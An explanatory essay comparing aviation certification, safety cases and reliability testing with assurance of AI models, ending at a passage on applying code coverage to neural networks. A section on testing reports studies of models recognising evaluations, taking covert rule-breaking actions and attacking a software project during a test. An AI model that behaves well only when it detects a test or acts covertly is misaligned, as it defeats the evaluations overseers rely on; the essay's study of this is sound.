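# Aviation safety standards as a model for understanding AI systems before deployment

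## How aircraft are approved and what the comparison with AI claims

Aviation safety assurance means justifying confidence that an aircraft will cause harm very rarely, if at all. Before a new type of airliner carries passengers, its maker has to find the ways it could fail, show that the dangerous ones are rare enough, and satisfy a government regulator on both points. Certification is the regulator's formal finding that the product meets the applicable safety rules. Engineers, AI developers and policymakers have suggested a similar discipline for companies that build advanced AI systems. The suggestion has force because the maker of a large AI model usually cannot explain why the model does what it does, as an aircraft maker usually can for a flight control computer.

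### What a regulator approves

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft in the United States. The agency dates from 1958, but its powers go back to the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for certifying aircraft and licensing pilots. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has done the same work in the European Union since 2003. Each agency certifies the aircraft types designed in its own jurisdiction, and the other then validates the certification under a bilateral agreement.

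The FAA issues type certificates only for the designs of what its *Original Design Approval Process* calls products: aircraft, aircraft engines and propellers. US rules in the eCFR also provide for the approval of "articles", which are materials, parts, components, processes and appliances. Software gets no certificate of its own. The FAA accepts it only as part of a specific function in a specific airplane because, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, hazards, the circumstances that could lead to harm, lie in a system's surroundings. Nobody can therefore judge a piece of code safe without knowing what it is connected to. Regulators do expect software to be of good general quality, much as they expect this of the metal in a wing, but that quality alone does not make the system or the wing safe.

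The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the approval process into seven phases. The applicant first briefs the FAA and files its applications. The FAA then sets the certification basis, the set of rules that the design must meet, and adds special conditions where a feature is too new for the existing rules, as it did for the data networks on the Boeing 787. Next, the applicant writes certification plans that state, regulation by regulation, which tests, analyses, inspections or simulations will show compliance, and the FAA decides whether those methods are sound. The FAA audits the factory and its quality system while the project moves toward the most rigorous phase. In that phase, the applicant supplies engineering data and safety assessments and flies the aircraft, while FAA staff inspect the prototypes and oversee the flight tests. The FAA approves the design with a type certificate and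 the maker's ability to build matching copies with a separate production certificate.

EASA's *Aircraft certification* describes four steps that follow the same course, and allows five years, with possible extensions, for certifying a large aircraft. Its examples of evidence include ground tests of whether the structure withstands bird strikes and fatigue. In both the US and Europe, the regulator and the manufacturer agree on what will count as proof before the manufacturer produces it, which makes it harder for the manufacturer to run many tests and report only the favorable ones.

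### The engineering behind the certificate

This paperwork would be of little use without a method for finding out what could go wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby, who specialize in software for critical systems, reduce that method to eight steps and use an autopilot as their running example.

Engineers begin by describing the system's environment, which includes the airplane's aerodynamics, the weather, the sensors and how often each one fails, and the trained pilots. They then write requirements that state what the system must do but not how. For example, an autopilot in altitude-hold mode must keep the airplane within a given altitude range. Next, they perform a hazard analysis, a search for circumstances that could lead to harm, such as the nose pitching down without a command. They use the hazards they find to write safety requirements. Some of these limit how often a failure may happen.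 Another forbids any single fault from causing a catastrophic failure condition, which in civil aviation means a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing.

The team then has to check that the safety requirements address every hazard. Engineers call this validation, and it tends to take several rounds. For example, a team that adds a fire suppression system to protect the electronics bay must then consider what happens when that system fails. Once the requirements are settled, the team specifies how the system will work, builds it, and checks that the finished product meets its requirements, which is called verification. Finally, the team argues that all of this work is enough to justify putting the aircraft into service.

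Bloomfield and Rushby say that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification. They trace the failures to validation and the steps before it. An egregious example is the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose design did not properly handle a fault in one sensor. If they are right, the difficult part of aviation safety is working out what the system must never do, and in what conditions. Checking the product against a finished list of these requirements is slow and expensive, but the industry knows how to do it.

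### Compliance with standards, and the British safety case

Makers of civil airliners mostly get approval by showing that their aircraft comply with rules and standards. Writers on AI often assume that airliners are approved through a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) lists aerospace first among the industries that have used safety cases, which is true of some parts of aviation but misleading about civil airliners.

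The central US regulation on aircraft systems runs to less than a page and does not mention software, as Rushby (2015) notes in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*. In essence, it requires that failures with very bad consequences be very rare and that no single failure be able to cause the worst ones. The FAA fills in the detail through advisory circulars, some of which recognise an industry standard, such as DO-178C for airborne software, as an acceptable means of compliance. According to Holloway (2015), in *Explicate ‘78*, compliance with DO-178C's predecessor was the primary route to approval for software on commercial airplanes for about two decades.

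The safety case developed in the British nuclear industry. Its formal introduction is usually dated to 1965, including by Feakins and colleagues, but the practice already existed. By Rushby's account, the industry had been writing safety cases for its designs since the 1950s, and legislation made them compulsory in 1965. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* credits a 1957 fire in a plutonium production pile at Windscale with bringing about the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and its nuclear inspectorate. The *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* consolidated earlier acts and requires a nuclear plant to have a licence. The duty to write a safety case comes from the conditions attached to that licence, as Wilkinson (2002) explains in *Safety Cases* and guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation confirms.

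Those early cases were narratives about a design and the reasons for it. In the late 1970s, Britain considered buying an American type of reactor that used computers for more of its functions, including the emergency shutdown system. Rushby reports that the engineers had no good way to fit computers into the narrative. They responded by requiring an explicit argument that explained how the evidence met the safety goals, and this was the beginning of the structured safety case.

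Other industries adopted safety cases, often after a disaster. After an explosion killed 28 people at a chemical plant in Flixborough in 1974 and dioxin was released at Seveso in Italy two years later, a European directive required chemical sites to produce safety reports. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after 167 people died on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988, and British railways followed. Military aviation came later. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* dates the British requirement for military aircraft to September 2002. Today the military regulation *RA 1205* requires a safety case for every aircraft on the UK military register, except some categories of drone. In air traffic management, EUROCONTROL distinguishes a unit safety case, for a service already running, from a project safety case, for a change to the system.

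A standard generally specifies the evidence and leaves the reasoning unstated, whereas under a safety case regime the developer selects the evidence and must argue that it is sufficient. *RA 1205* states that "evidence without argument is unexplained and therefore meaningless". Two old British laws that Wilkinson quotes illustrate the difference in regulatory style. Rules from 1965 prohibited using a power press after its tools had been set until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. The Factories Act of 1961 required only that "Every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced", and left the factory to work out which parts were dangerous and how to fence them.

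In practice, prescriptive rules and safety cases overlap. The US regulation on aircraft systems sets a goal without prescribing a design. In the regimes Wilkinson describes, an accepted safety case acts as a rule, because it is an offence to run an installation in any way other than the case sets out. DO-178C lists an assurance case (the broader term for this kind of argument, whatever property it concerns) as one way to justify an unconventional method. Holloway set out to uncover the argument implicit in DO-178C itself. According to an FAA report on the same subject, the warrants, or reasons for thinking that a piece of evidence supports a claim, are difficult to discern.

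In both traditions, the maker or operator must show that the system is safe for a defined use, and an independent authority can refuse permission. Safety records do not settle which tradition is better. Rushby reports that reportable accidents in the British offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade after it adopted safety cases, but other things also changed after the Piper Alpha disaster, and civil aviation achieved its excellent safety record mostly through standards.

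Rushby notes that standards draw on experience with earlier systems and are scrutinised by a whole industry, but may miss the hazards of something new. A safety case can fit a new kind of system, but perhaps only its developers and one regulator will ever read it closely. Both approaches are difficult for advanced AI, because developers have little experience on which to base a standard and few outsiders are equipped to scrutinise a safety case written for a single system.

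### How a neural network gets its behaviour

Both kinds of assurance rely on somebody knowing how the product works. Programmers write conventional flight software line by line, and they can say what each line is for. A neural network, the technology behind current AI models, is a long chain of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, governed by adjustable numbers called weights. People choose the layout of the arithmetic, the training examples and the measure of error, but an automatic procedure sets the weights.

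A network with a single weight *w* is enough to show the procedure. Suppose it multiplies its input by *w*, and the training data contain one example, in which an input of 2 should give an output of 6. If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2, which is too low by 4. The training program works out how the squared error would change if *w* changed slightly, and moves *w* a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

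new *w* = old *w* − step size × slope of the error

Here the slope is −16. With a step size of 0.05, *w* rises to 1.8 and the output to 3.6. A second round raises *w* to 2.28, and further rounds bring it ever closer to 3. That value comes from the example and the rule for reducing error, without anyone typing it in.

Large models have billions of weights or more and are trained on a sizeable share of the text that people have written. The model starts with random weights and predicts the next fragment of a text. The training program then adjusts all the weights to make the right fragment a little more likely, and repeats this process an enormous number of times. Later rounds of training push the model toward answers that human raters prefer or that score well on automatic checks.

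The one-weight network is easy to understand because its weight has a single function. In a large network, weights have no assigned functions, and each behaviour depends on many weights that also contribute to many unrelated behaviours. The makers can look up every number and replay every multiplication, but they lack what an engineer would call a specification, an account of how the network works that would let someone predict what it will do in an untested case. Interpretability research tries to recover such an account after training.

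This undermines the eight steps in two places. Bloomfield and Rushby find it difficult to specify how any system built on machine learning works and to verify it, since both tasks depend on understanding the implementation. General-purpose models also lack a settled context for requirements or hazard analysis, because their makers intend them for a wide range of applications and do not know the environment in which a customer will use them. That leaves testing from the outside, including red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby judge that such methods "deliver very low confidence". On a page about self-driving cars for the research institute SRI, Rushby similarly writes that conventional software has well-established assurance methods with a good record, but that deep learning components are not amenable to them.

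### Three claims that travel together

A person who says that governments should treat AI the way they treat aircraft may mean any of these things:

1. AI models should pass tests and gain approval before release.
2. Their makers should understand how they work before release.
3. A structured argument should connect the evidence about a model to the claim that it is safe.

The comparison with AI makes several claims, and one can be true without another. They are easy to confuse because aviation has long combined approval with understanding, and its standards rest on at least an implied argument for safety.

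A government could approve AI systems on test results alone, without requiring anyone to explain how the network works. Feakins and colleagues object to justifying safety this way. They write that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that not crashing during tests is only part of the reason. But their objection is to tests that come at the end, and they propose managing risk from the start of development. A company could do much of that without being able to interpret its network's weights.

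Bloomfield and Rushby strongly favour structured arguments, but they accept that detailed understanding of a learned model is hard to get at present. Where a component allows only weak assurance, they would have the surrounding system compensate, for example with a guard, a simpler and well-understood component that checks the doubtful one during operation. On this view, somebody still has to understand why the whole system is safe, but the network inside it may stay opaque. Much of the disagreement over whether makers must understand their models arises because some people mean understanding the network and others mean understanding why the whole system is safe.

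According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects that safety cases for advanced AI have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they distort how people think about the risks. He would have developers drop the structured argument and concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a properly run safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, since both distrust a document written at the end to justify a decision already made.

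Companies can also adopt safety cases without a regulator, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include them in their own safety policies. Wilkinson, who managed offshore safety regulation in Australia, would have doubted that this is enough. In Wilkinson's account, the operator always knows the installation better than the regulator does, but the regulator is useful because the prospect of a competent challenge, backed by legal power, gives the operator a reason to do the analysis rigorously.

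How far anyone can hold one of these claims without the others depends largely on what tests can establish. If tests could show that a dangerous failure is as rare as it needs to be, approval based on test results alone would be workable, and an explanation of the network or an elaborate argument would add little. If tests can't show this, the missing confidence has to come from knowledge of how the system works or from safeguards around it, and someone has to argue that these are sufficient.

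## Why testing alone cannot show that a critical system is safe

Whether testing can show that a system is safe depends on how rare dangerous failures must be. In civil aviation, FAA guidance requires catastrophic failure conditions to be so unlikely that none is expected during the combined service life of all airplanes of a given type. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) convert this requirement into a rate. The airplanes of a modern type together make between 100 million and 1 billion flights averaging about 90 minutes, or between 150 million and 1.5 billion flight hours. To keep the expected number of catastrophic failures to about one or fewer, the rate must be around one per billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

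The figure is less extreme than it looks when spread over a fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years. If one critical system on each aircraft fails at this rate, there is about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in the fleet over that time. An airliner has many critical systems, so they did not think the requirement unreasonable.

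### What a clean test record can prove

Suppose that a system fails at some constant but unknown rate. It has run for *n* hours without failing, and the testers know nothing else about it. Littlewood and Strigini show that the chance of it running for another *t* hours without failing is then:

*n* / (*n* + *t*)

A system that has run for some number of hours without failure has an even chance of running that long again without failure. After a thousand failure-free hours, it has a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000 and about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting another billion. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, testers would first have to observe a billion failure-free hours, which would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with a thousand copies running at once.

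Littlewood and Strigini accept that this way of representing ignorance is open to dispute, but they point out that classical statistics gives answers within a factor of ten or so, while the gap between what testers can observe and what is required is far larger.

NASA engineers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) by analyzing life testing, in which testers run copies of a product until some of them fail. They considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which means about ten billion hours between failures. Testers with one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for one failure, and testers with 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. These systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten copies.

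Butler and Finelli also asked whether engineers could save time by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. In one of six programs from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to less than 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target and would need about 340,000 years to find the last one. Across the six programs, the estimated time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

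Debugging slows down over time because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so they take longer to find and removing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives one input a month in use and testers can give it ten a second, it would need only 16 days of testing. Flight control software handles ten or more inputs every second of a flight, so the exception doesn't apply to it.

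Western aviation regulators kept the number, but *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) explains that the regulators require no statistical argument about design faults from makers that comply with guidelines such as DO-178C. DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements of the development process because, according to a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

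Some people have cited the statistical argument to defend this arrangement. Littlewood and Strigini reject that use of their work in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Their mathematics shows that testing cannot prove a one-in-a-billion failure rate, but it doesn't follow that good engineering practice proves one.

### Knowing something before the tests begin

The formula above applies to testers who know only that the system has not failed yet. Aviation engineers know more because they have also examined the requirements, the design and the code. This examination can justify some confidence that the system has no dangerous faults, and therefore that no such fault will ever cause it to fail. It can't measure a failure rate.

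Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, worked out how to combine that confidence with test results. Let *P* be the probability, before testing, that the system is free of dangerous faults. If it does have faults, let *q* be its chance of failing each time someone uses it. After *n* uses without a failure, the chance of surviving *m* more is:

[*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ]

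Nobody knows *q*, so the method uses the value that gives the most pessimistic answer. That value is a moderate one, because if *q* were high, a faulty system would almost certainly have failed during the tests, and if *q* were tiny, the faults would hardly matter later. The method is called conservative Bayesian inference. It is Bayesian because it updates a prior belief using evidence, and conservative because it assumes the worst about whatever the assessor can't specify.

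Bishop and colleagues calculated that when *P* is 0.93, a record of operation without failure supports 95% confidence that the system will survive another ten times as much operation. Without any prior knowledge of the system, testers could give it only a 9% chance of surviving that long. Bloomfield and Rushby use this tenfold gain as a rule of thumb for traditionally assured systems.

But to be 95% sure that a system will get through a hundred times its past operation without failing, an assessor must already be about 95% confident before testing that it has no faults, so the tests add almost nothing. Bishop and colleagues say that their reasoning "does not create evidence out of thin air".

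Even a tenfold gain leaves 100 million hours of testing, so Bloomfield and Rushby add a second idea, bootstrapping. At first, a maker needs confidence only about the first year of flying, not the whole life of the fleet. Only a few aircraft fly that year, for perhaps 100,000 hours in total, and 10,000 hours of testing would be enough to cover that. If the year passes without a dangerous failure, that experience adds to confidence about the next year, when more aircraft are flying.

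A clean record covers a shorter future period when a fleet is growing. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, a clean record supports five times as much further operation as the fleet has already completed. If the fleet stays the same size, one clean year covers the next five. If it grows at a steady rate from nothing, the first year covers only about the next year and a half, because more vehicles accumulate operating time faster. A sudden jump in production shortens the period further.

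Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, has criticised bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulating experience. Bloomfield and Rushby report that he accepts bootstrapping where there is justified confidence beforehand, but he points out that it exposes early users to more risk than later ones. They concede this but reply that the estimated risk is tolerable at every stage and that successful service lowers it further.

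The reply addresses how large the early risk is, but not who should bear it. Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that a fall in total risk can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. For example, an early self-driving taxi can endanger pedestrians who never agreed to the risk, while its passengers at least chose to ride in it.

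There is also the possibility that the prior confidence is mistaken. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give a simple calculation. Suppose that assessors are 99% sure that a system's chance of failure is at most 10⁻⁹ per use, and that they are certain it is no worse than 10⁻³. The most they can say about the next use is that the risk is no higher than:

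0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

The 1% doubt about the claim makes the risk ten thousand times higher than the claimed 10⁻⁹. Claiming 10⁻¹² instead would barely change that risk, whereas halving the doubt would halve it. The paper cites the Boeing 737 MAX as one example of how badly a carefully reviewed safety claim can go wrong.

Machine learning weakens this approach because it removes much of the basis for prior confidence. Bishop and colleagues think that a substantial chance of having no faults is plausible for very simple systems, but generally not for the control functions of self-driving cars. They cite an earlier calculation that a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than the average American driver. An assessor who started with 90% confidence that the car was a hundred times safer than the average driver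 would need only 69 million miles. But a developer who can't explain how the network works would struggle to justify that initial confidence.

Repairs are also less dependable in machine learning systems than in conventional software, where an engineer can usually locate a fault and check the correction. Bishop and colleagues warn that attempts to repair a machine learning system may make its failure rate rise and fall with no clear downward trend. After each update, it is also unclear how much of the system's earlier record still applies.

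### Ten thousand clean conversations

Suppose a company is about to release a chat model and wants to know how often the model will fail in some serious way, such as by giving a user a dangerous medical instruction. It runs 10,000 test conversations and finds no failures.

Suppose a company tests a model in 10,000 conversations and sees no failures. If the true chance of failure per conversation is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. This drops to 5% when *p* is about 3 in 10,000, which is therefore the 95% upper bound on *p*. If the public then holds a billion conversations a day with the model, the test result is compatible with as many as 300,000 failures a day. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the company can't tell from this test. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, it would need about 3 billion test conversations without a failure.

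A 95% bound of this sort means that a model with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test. This is easily misread as a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, but an assessor needs a prior belief about the rate to conclude that. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) stresses that the two kinds of confidence have radically different meanings, although people base decisions on both.

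A chat model is easier to test at length than a flight computer because its maker can run thousands of copies at once and faster than people type. Running 3 billion test conversations would be expensive but not absurd. In this respect, a chat model looks more like the slow system in Butler and Finelli's exception. Littlewood and Strigini observed that by 2011 faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible for conventional software too. The main doubts then concerned the quality of the test set-up and of the method for judging whether each test had passed, rather than the number of tests. More conversations would not remove either doubt about an AI model.

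### What the number of tests leaves out

The arithmetic holds only if the test conversations are a random sample of real ones. Bloomfield and Rushby call this very demanding even for modest targets, because testers need an accurate picture of how people will use the system. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. The maker of a general-purpose model knows even less about its future users, some of whom will try to make it fail. A failure that would occur once in a billion randomly sampled conversations may occur every time for someone who has found the wording that triggers it, and that person can post the wording online.

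Safe use in one setting adds only a little evidence that a system will be safe in the next. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through an example for self-driving vehicles that have completed 200 test scenarios in a new setting without a failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises the guaranteed confidence in their safety from 0.844 to about 0.899, after which further scenarios add little. Even this small gain depends on the assessor having good reason to think the new setting is no harder than the old one.

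Tests can also be too similar to one another. Ten thousand conversations written from fifty templates contain much less information than ten thousand independent ones. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that if a system can't plausibly be perfect and its tests may be correlated, passing more tests can eventually reduce an assessor's confidence. A very long run without failures may be a sign that the tests keep checking the same thing.

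The company also needs a way to decide whether each conversation was a failure. Testers can compare a flight computer's output with a specification, but the judge for a chat model is often another AI model, with some checks by people. If the judge misses half of all failures, the upper bound in the example doubles to 6 in 10,000. If it never detects one kind of failure, the test gives no upper bound on how often that kind occurs, however many conversations the company runs.

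Poor records can mislead a safety assessment even when failures are correctly identified. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a safety monitor in a self-driving car, which can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a danger. Some logs record that the monitor failed but not which type of failure occurred. They found that assessors who try to use such logs cautiously may still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. They also describe a problem that arises with any safeguard that intervenes. A safe outcome after the car brakes does not show that it needed to brake, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if it had not.

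The last assumption is that the model behaves the same way during a test as in ordinary use. This is rarely a concern for conventional flight software, which cannot tell a well-made simulation from a flight. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured whether models can tell the difference by asking them to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, while the human comparison group scored 0.92. Both people and models were better at spotting tests in which a model acts as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps.

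There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. In tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, they also found that awareness of being tested makes covert actions less common, so they could not rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement. The UK AI Security Institute faced the same ambiguity in 2026, when it replayed an incident in which a model had attacked a real software project during a test. Newer models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were in a test.

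A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would pose a worse problem than a shortage of tests. Even a billion clean results would describe its behaviour in tests very precisely but provide almost no information about its behaviour elsewhere. Making test scenarios more realistic helps, but testers have to keep doing it as models get better at distinguishing tests from real use.

### Whether AI needs a number

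Aviation could set a numerical target because it had a definite harm to prevent, a natural unit of exposure (the flight hour), and a fleet across which to count both. AI developers also have harms to prevent, and many users, but there is little agreement on what unit of exposure to use.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a rough scale in which weak assurance would correspond to a failure rate of about 10⁻³, modest assurance to 10⁻⁶ and strong assurance to 10⁻⁹. For risks to human existence they suggest 10⁻¹², which they call exceptional. They describe all these figures as speculative, since the right value depends on how many systems are in use, what people do with them and how bad the harm would be.

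*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) includes a sketch of what a developer might submit. It defines unacceptable risk as a chance of 10⁻⁷ or more per year that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths, a threshold offered only as an illustration. By the same arithmetic as for the chat model, a developer would need about 30 million years of operation without such an event to support a claim, from experience alone, that the risk is below this threshold. The sketch therefore relies on an argument that the model lacks the ability to cause such harm, which evaluations of dangerous capabilities would support. The risk estimate then depends on whether experts have correctly identified the abilities that matter, which no number of passed tests can establish.

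Technical calculation doesn't settle what the threshold should be either. Americans have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles driven, so a target of one death per billion miles for self-driving cars would be roughly a tenfold improvement. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought even a tenfold improvement would be nowhere near enough. Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year, and he thought 320 deaths from driverless cars would be a disaster. In their paper on AI safety frameworks, Bloomfield and Rushby complain that developers and governments have not worked out which risks are tolerable, or who should decide.

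Littlewood and Strigini describe respected, experienced engineers who regard probabilities for design faults as a waste of resources and an invitation to self-delusion. Their objection has some merit. In 2011 the proposed design for a British nuclear reactor required a protection system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per demand, a hundred times stricter than the figure for the Sizewell B plant about 20 years earlier, although methods of checking such claims had not improved to match. A company could similarly write 10⁻⁷ into an AI safety policy with no way of checking whether it had met that figure.

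Littlewood and Strigini still defend probabilities, arguing that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone quantifies it. For AI, their argument is strongest for failures that can be recognised and counted, such as wrong drug doses or leaked personal data. A company can set a target for these, test against it and compare the results with what happens after release. For catastrophic harms, tests can't show that a system meets the target, but the target does show how much of a safety claim the tests leave unsupported. A developer that claimed a risk of 10⁻⁷ based on 10,000 conversations without a failure would have to explain where the rest of its confidence came from.

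## How aviation traces each component to a purpose, and why trained networks break the chain

Knowing what each part of an aircraft is for gives its makers much of the confidence that tests can't. Through a practice called traceability, they keep two-way written links between every requirement and the design, code and tests that fulfil it. If an inspector asks why a line of code is in a flight control computer, the maker should have an answer on file. Nobody can give such an answer for any individual weight in a large neural network.

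### One autopilot function from start to finish

The autopilot's altitude hold function shows in more detail how Bloomfield and Rushby's eight steps work in practice. Four industry documents guide the work, and *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) explains how they fit together. ARP4754 (now in edition B) guides the development of whole aircraft systems, and ARP4761 (now in edition A) sets out methods for assessing their safety. DO-178C then applies to the software and DO-254 to the electronic hardware.

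The engineers first describe the environment, including how the airplane responds when the elevator moves and how gusts disturb it. They then write a requirement, such as keeping the airplane within 100 feet of the altitude the pilot selected.

For the hazard analysis, engineers ask what would happen if a function stopped, worked incorrectly, or activated when it shouldn't. If altitude hold switches off with a warning, the pilots fly by hand and little harm is done. A slow descent without a warning is more serious, and a sharp push of the nose toward the ground could destroy the airplane. The worst credible effect determines the function's design assurance level, which sets how rigorously the developers must work. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) lists what each level requires of software tests. The tutorial covers DO-178B,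 but DO-178C kept these requirements.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every statement, every outcome of every decision, and the separate effect of every condition in a decision |
| B | Hazardous | Every statement and every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No set amount, but tests must cover the high-level requirements |
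| E | None | No set amount |

Level A work is expensive, so engineers try to keep critical functions small and separate them from everything else on the aircraft, a practice called partitioning.

The safety requirements for altitude hold might limit how far the autopilot can move the elevator and add a separate monitor that disconnects the autopilot if the nose drops too fast. During validation, the team then finds that the monitor introduces a new hazard, because it could disconnect the autopilot at a bad moment, so they have to analyze that too.

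The specification then sets out how the function will work, in enough detail for programmers to write the code. Some requirements only appear at this point. For example, pressure readings are noisy, so the programmers may decide to average them over a second or two. The original requirement didn't include averaging, which delays the autopilot's response to a real change in altitude. The industry calls this a derived requirement, a term Bloomfield and Rushby find confusing because the requirement isn't derived from the ones above it. The programmers must report it to the systems engineers, who check whether it creates a new hazard.

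Verification consists mostly of code reviews, automated code analysis, and tests. The developers also trace each line of code to a requirement and each requirement to code, which exposes missing functions and code that has no reason to be there. The eighth step, arguing that this work is sufficient, consists mostly of showing that it complies with these standards.

### What verification has to show

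The FAA sponsored an effort to reduce the many objectives in these standards to a few basic ones. The working group arrived at three, called the Overarching Properties, and Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, give their definitions. In slightly plainer words, they are:

- **Intent:** the written description of what the product should do is correct and complete, measured against what people need from it, including what the safety assessment calls for.
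- **Correctness:** the product does what the description says, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the description does not call for has no unacceptable effect on safety.

Suppose an altitude hold stays within 100 feet of its set altitude by diving violently back to it. This would be a failure of intent if nobody had written down that the system must fly smoothly. A programmer's typing a plus sign instead of a minus would be a failure of correctness.

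Innocuity is less familiar. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a team that needs a few trigonometric functions and installs a whole software library to get them. The rest of the library is now on the aircraft, and someone must show that it can't do harm. Tests based on requirements are poorly suited to this, because the unintended functions have no requirements to test against.

### Four tests for one decision

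Aviation deals with unintended functions partly by measuring coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercise. Developers write tests from the requirements, run them, and look for code that never ran. That code may point to a missing test or a missing requirement, or it may serve no purpose. Hayhurst and colleagues stress that developers may not fill the gap with a test written from the code, because someone who does this tends to accept whatever the code does as correct.

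Level A software has to meet the strictest measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Unlike the less strict measures, it requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome while the other conditions stay the same.

Suppose altitude hold may engage only if the pilot has selected it (A) and either the main altitude sensor (B) or the backup (C) is working. In code, this is "A and (B or C)". Three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

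| Test | A: selected | B: main sensor works | C: backup works | Altitude hold engages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A has an effect of its own. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. If the programmer had forgotten the backup sensor and written "A and B", test 4 would have failed.

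In general, a decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, compared with 2ⁿ to try every combination. The saving is small here but grows quickly with the number of conditions. Hayhurst and colleagues report a count of about 20,000 logical expressions in five level A systems from the 1990s. Of these expressions, 80% had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. At 100 tests a second, trying every combination of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests.

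The rule doesn't catch every mistake. If the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "(A and B) or C", all four tests above still pass, and they satisfy MC/DC for the faulty code too. But the faulty autopilot would engage without being selected whenever the backup sensor was working. A tester who started from the requirement "never engage unless selected" would probably try that case and find the mistake. Coverage checks whether people have tested the requirements thoroughly, but it is a poor substitute for thinking about them.

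Many developers have doubted that MC/DC is worth the cost. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* cites a 1999 survey in which 74% of respondents called the cost substantial or nearly prohibitive. It also cites a case study by Dupuy and Leveson, in which the extra tests found important errors and cost little more than reaching a lower level of coverage.

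### The same rule applied to a network

The one-weight network described earlier, which learned to multiply by 3, runs on a single line of code that multiplies the input by *w*. One test executes that line and achieves complete coverage, and it would still do so if training had gone wrong and left *w* at −50.

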